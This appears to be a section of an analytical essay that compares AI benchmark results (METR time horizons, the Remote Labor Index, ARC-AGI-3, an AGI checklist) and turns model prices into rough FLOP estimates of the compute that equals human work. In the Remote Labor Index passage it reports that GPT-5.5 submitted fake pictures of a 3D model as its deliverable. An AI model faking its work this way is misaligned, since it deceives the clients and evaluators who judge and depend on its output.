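METR extended its task set in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The human reference has become weaker for the longest tasks. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue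 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The update also included work that a computer can't mark, and the models did badly on it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A one-week horizon means that a system succeeds on half its attempts at tasks that would take a person a week. This doesn't mean it could replace a worker for a week, since few employers would accept that success rate from a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to any broken ones. It also notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when the work is scored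 automatically.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking about 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

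OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a much shorter horizon. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and on 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. By METR's definition, that puts the horizon at around two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

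In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such records that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, because their designers favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. The two sets of figures come from different tasks and different ways of judging success, so the gap between them isn't a precise correction factor. But the gap is large, and Naam's explanation fits METR's finding about judging work as a whole.

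### Paid remote work

The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are closer to ordinary employment. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay on the platform Upwork. The projects include logos, animations, architectural drawings, sound editing and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects for which the agent's work is judged good enough for a reasonable client to accept.

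The best system at the launch in October 2025 managed 2.5 percent. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*, a Dutch news report, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Astra scored nearly perfectly on unfamiliar games but failed four out of five of these projects. Machines do best at sound, images, reports and data gathering. They have the most trouble with projects whose parts must agree with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

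The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months and AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score can double only once more before it passes 80 percent, so the trend can't last much longer. The index also leaves out conversations with clients and projects that run for months, which are a large part of many remote jobs.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes how the testers ran the agents. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. Each agent had up to 24 hours and its own GPU. The testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, because its tokens cost more, and the other models up to $50. They also had a second AI agent review the work as a demanding client would and return it for correction until the reviewer approved the work or the budget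 ran out.

How long people took was a poor guide to difficulty across such varied projects, unlike in programming. When the testers tried replacing the human judges with AI, the AI judges rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could tell they were fake only by opening the model itself.

### Physical work

Tests of robots rarely include a human comparison. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That figure means little without the success rate and speed of the people who do the same sorting. It also covers only one repetitive task, while a person who sorts parts can usually do many others, such as driving and cooking.

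The computing a robot uses should be easier to measure than a chatbot's if the robot runs on its own processor, because the processor's rating sets a maximum. A robotics company that published that rating, along with how long people take to do tasks when operating the same robot by remote control, would provide a direct test of F for physical work.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark along with objections that the highest scores depended on OpenAI's own setup. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra a step change in capability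 but said it was not claiming the model is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Under that definition, Astra's 20.8 percent score on freelance projects counts against the claim, at least for work that freelancers do alone at a computer.

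In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with a checklist. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide cognition into ten abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
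| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are older than Astra, which would surely do better on several rows. The scores for long-term memory are zero because developers keep a language model's parameters fixed after training. The model can keep notes, but it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. The harness that raised Astra's score to 99.9 percent works around this limit for the length of a game.

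Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and a high total can hide a disabling weakness. A person who scored 90 because they could not form new memories would be unable to hold most jobs. The checklist also excludes physical skill. It is most useful for showing how uneven AI systems' abilities are compared with a person's.

Newer models are uneven in other ways. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what its user wanted. This is one writer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, but it agrees with METR's results on tasks that require judgement.

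### Converting prices into operations

To compare these results with estimates of F, we divide the machine's total FLOP on a task by the seconds a person takes. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their leading models or the FLOP those models use, but we can roughly estimate the FLOP from prices. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives Astra's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the same as for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

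Suppose that Astra has between 100 billion and 1 trillion active parameters, or 2 to 20 times as many as Mistral Large 4. Each token then takes 2e11 to 2e12 FLOP. The 99.9 percent run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. ARC Prize has made 25 of its 135 games public, and if the set used for this run contains half of the rest, it has 55 games:

$18,817 ÷ 55 games ≈ $340 per game

$340 buys 7 million tokens if the model wrote them all, or 34 million if it read them all

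7e6 × 2e11 ≈ 1.4e18 FLOP, and 3.4e7 × 2e12 ≈ 7e19 FLOP

People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every 600 seconds. At that rate, the computation comes to 2e15 to 1e17 FLOP per second of human time.

We can make a rough check from the price, without knowing the model's size. If OpenAI charges at least what the computing costs, and an H100 rents for about $3 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, $340 pays for at most 1.6e20 FLOP, or 3e17 FLOP per second of human time. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, so the true maximum could be several times higher.

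The same method works for the Remote Labor Index if we assume that Claude Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit and token prices as Fable 5, and was about the same size as Astra. At those prices, $150 buys 3 to 15 million tokens. The median project took a person 41,400 seconds.

| Test and model | Person's time | Machine's result | FLOP per second of human time | Maximum from price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
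| Turing test, Llama 3.1 | 5 minutes | judged human in 56% of games | about 3e13 | |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes per game | 99.9% | 2e15 to 1e17 | 3e17 |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 | 11.5 hours (median) | 41.3% of projects | 1e13 to 7e14 | 2e15 |

For the freelance projects, we should also count the agent's own GPU. If that was an A100, as in July, and the agent kept it fully busy for 24 hours, it would add about 6e14, which could bring the total slightly above 1e15.

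All three results fall within or close to Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence. The difference between the last two rows is more informative. Per second of human time, the games took at least three times as much computing as the freelance work, and perhaps thousands of times as much. F has to cover tasks that need more computing, such as the games, as well. A likely reason for the difference is that people take in a screen at a glance, while the model has to process many tokens for each one.

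The price of a run is also an unreliable measure of how much reasoning the model did. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at its highest effort setting, and 35.2 percent for nearly $50,000 with reasoning turned off. Reasoning presumably prevented many wasted moves. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter harness used 49 percent fewer tokens.

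ARC Prize paid its players about $12.78 per game attempted, and calculated that powering a brain for those ten minutes would use 0.067 cents of electricity. Astra's $340 is about 27 times the player's fee and 500,000 times the cost of the brain's electricity. The second ratio is misleading, because OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit, while the brain's figure covers only energy.

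At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, and one in ten used $23,000 or more. With the same assumptions about price and size, the median comes to 3e14 to 2e16 FLOP for each second of an eight-hour day. The researchers were also working, so this isn't the computing needed to replace them.

To turn these estimates into measurements, a developer would have to publish the model's FLOP per token and the number of tokens it read and wrote on each task, including hidden reasoning and text reused from memory. The developer would also have to account for every attempt, check and outside tool used, and state the precision of the arithmetic.

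A company that wanted to keep its model's size secret could publish only the total FLOP. These totals would be most useful alongside METR's time horizons, since METR already has data on how long people take on its tasks. Elapsed time can't replace total FLOP. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but readers can't convert that to FLOP without knowing how many chips were running.

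### What the successes and failures imply for F

A supporter of low estimates can point to how much machines already do with modest running compute. A model of known size did about as well as people in conversation at around 3e13 FLOP per second of human time. Another completed two-fifths of a varied set of paid projects, probably at around 1e15 or less. The share of acceptable projects rose from 2.5 to 41 percent in 13 months, far too quickly to be explained by easier projects or a decline in human ability. If better software keeps raising the success rate with similar compute, F for this kind of work is probably near or below 1e15.

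But the budgets may not have stayed similar. The Center for AI Safety says its checking agent turns extra money into better work, so part of the rise came from using more computing per project. The games are the only test here that a machine has almost completely mastered, and they support a figure of only 2e15 to 1e17.

A sceptic can answer that these successes leave out much of what people do. Models remain unreliable on long tasks and weak at judgement, do not learn lasting skills on the job, and have barely been compared with people at physical work. They also reach human level only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Astra needed fewer moves than people to master a new game, which is some evidence that machines do not always learn slowly, but it had already had long training, the content of which is unknown.

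How much these gaps matter for F depends on how much computing it would take to close them. If a model learned continually by ordinary training on everything it processed, the total would only triple, because training on a token takes about three times as much computing as processing it. In the best case, repeated attempts could fix unreliability with a similarly small increase in computing. A machine that succeeds half the time and can recognise its own successes would fail ten independent attempts in a row only about one time in a thousand.

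That best case rarely applies. A model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again, and the AI judges in the Remote Labor Index could not reliably tell good work from bad. No one has shown that ordinary training can give a model the lasting, flexible learning that people have. If closing these gaps takes a new method, the amount of computing it would need is unknown. For physical work, there is not yet a measured success on which to base an estimate.
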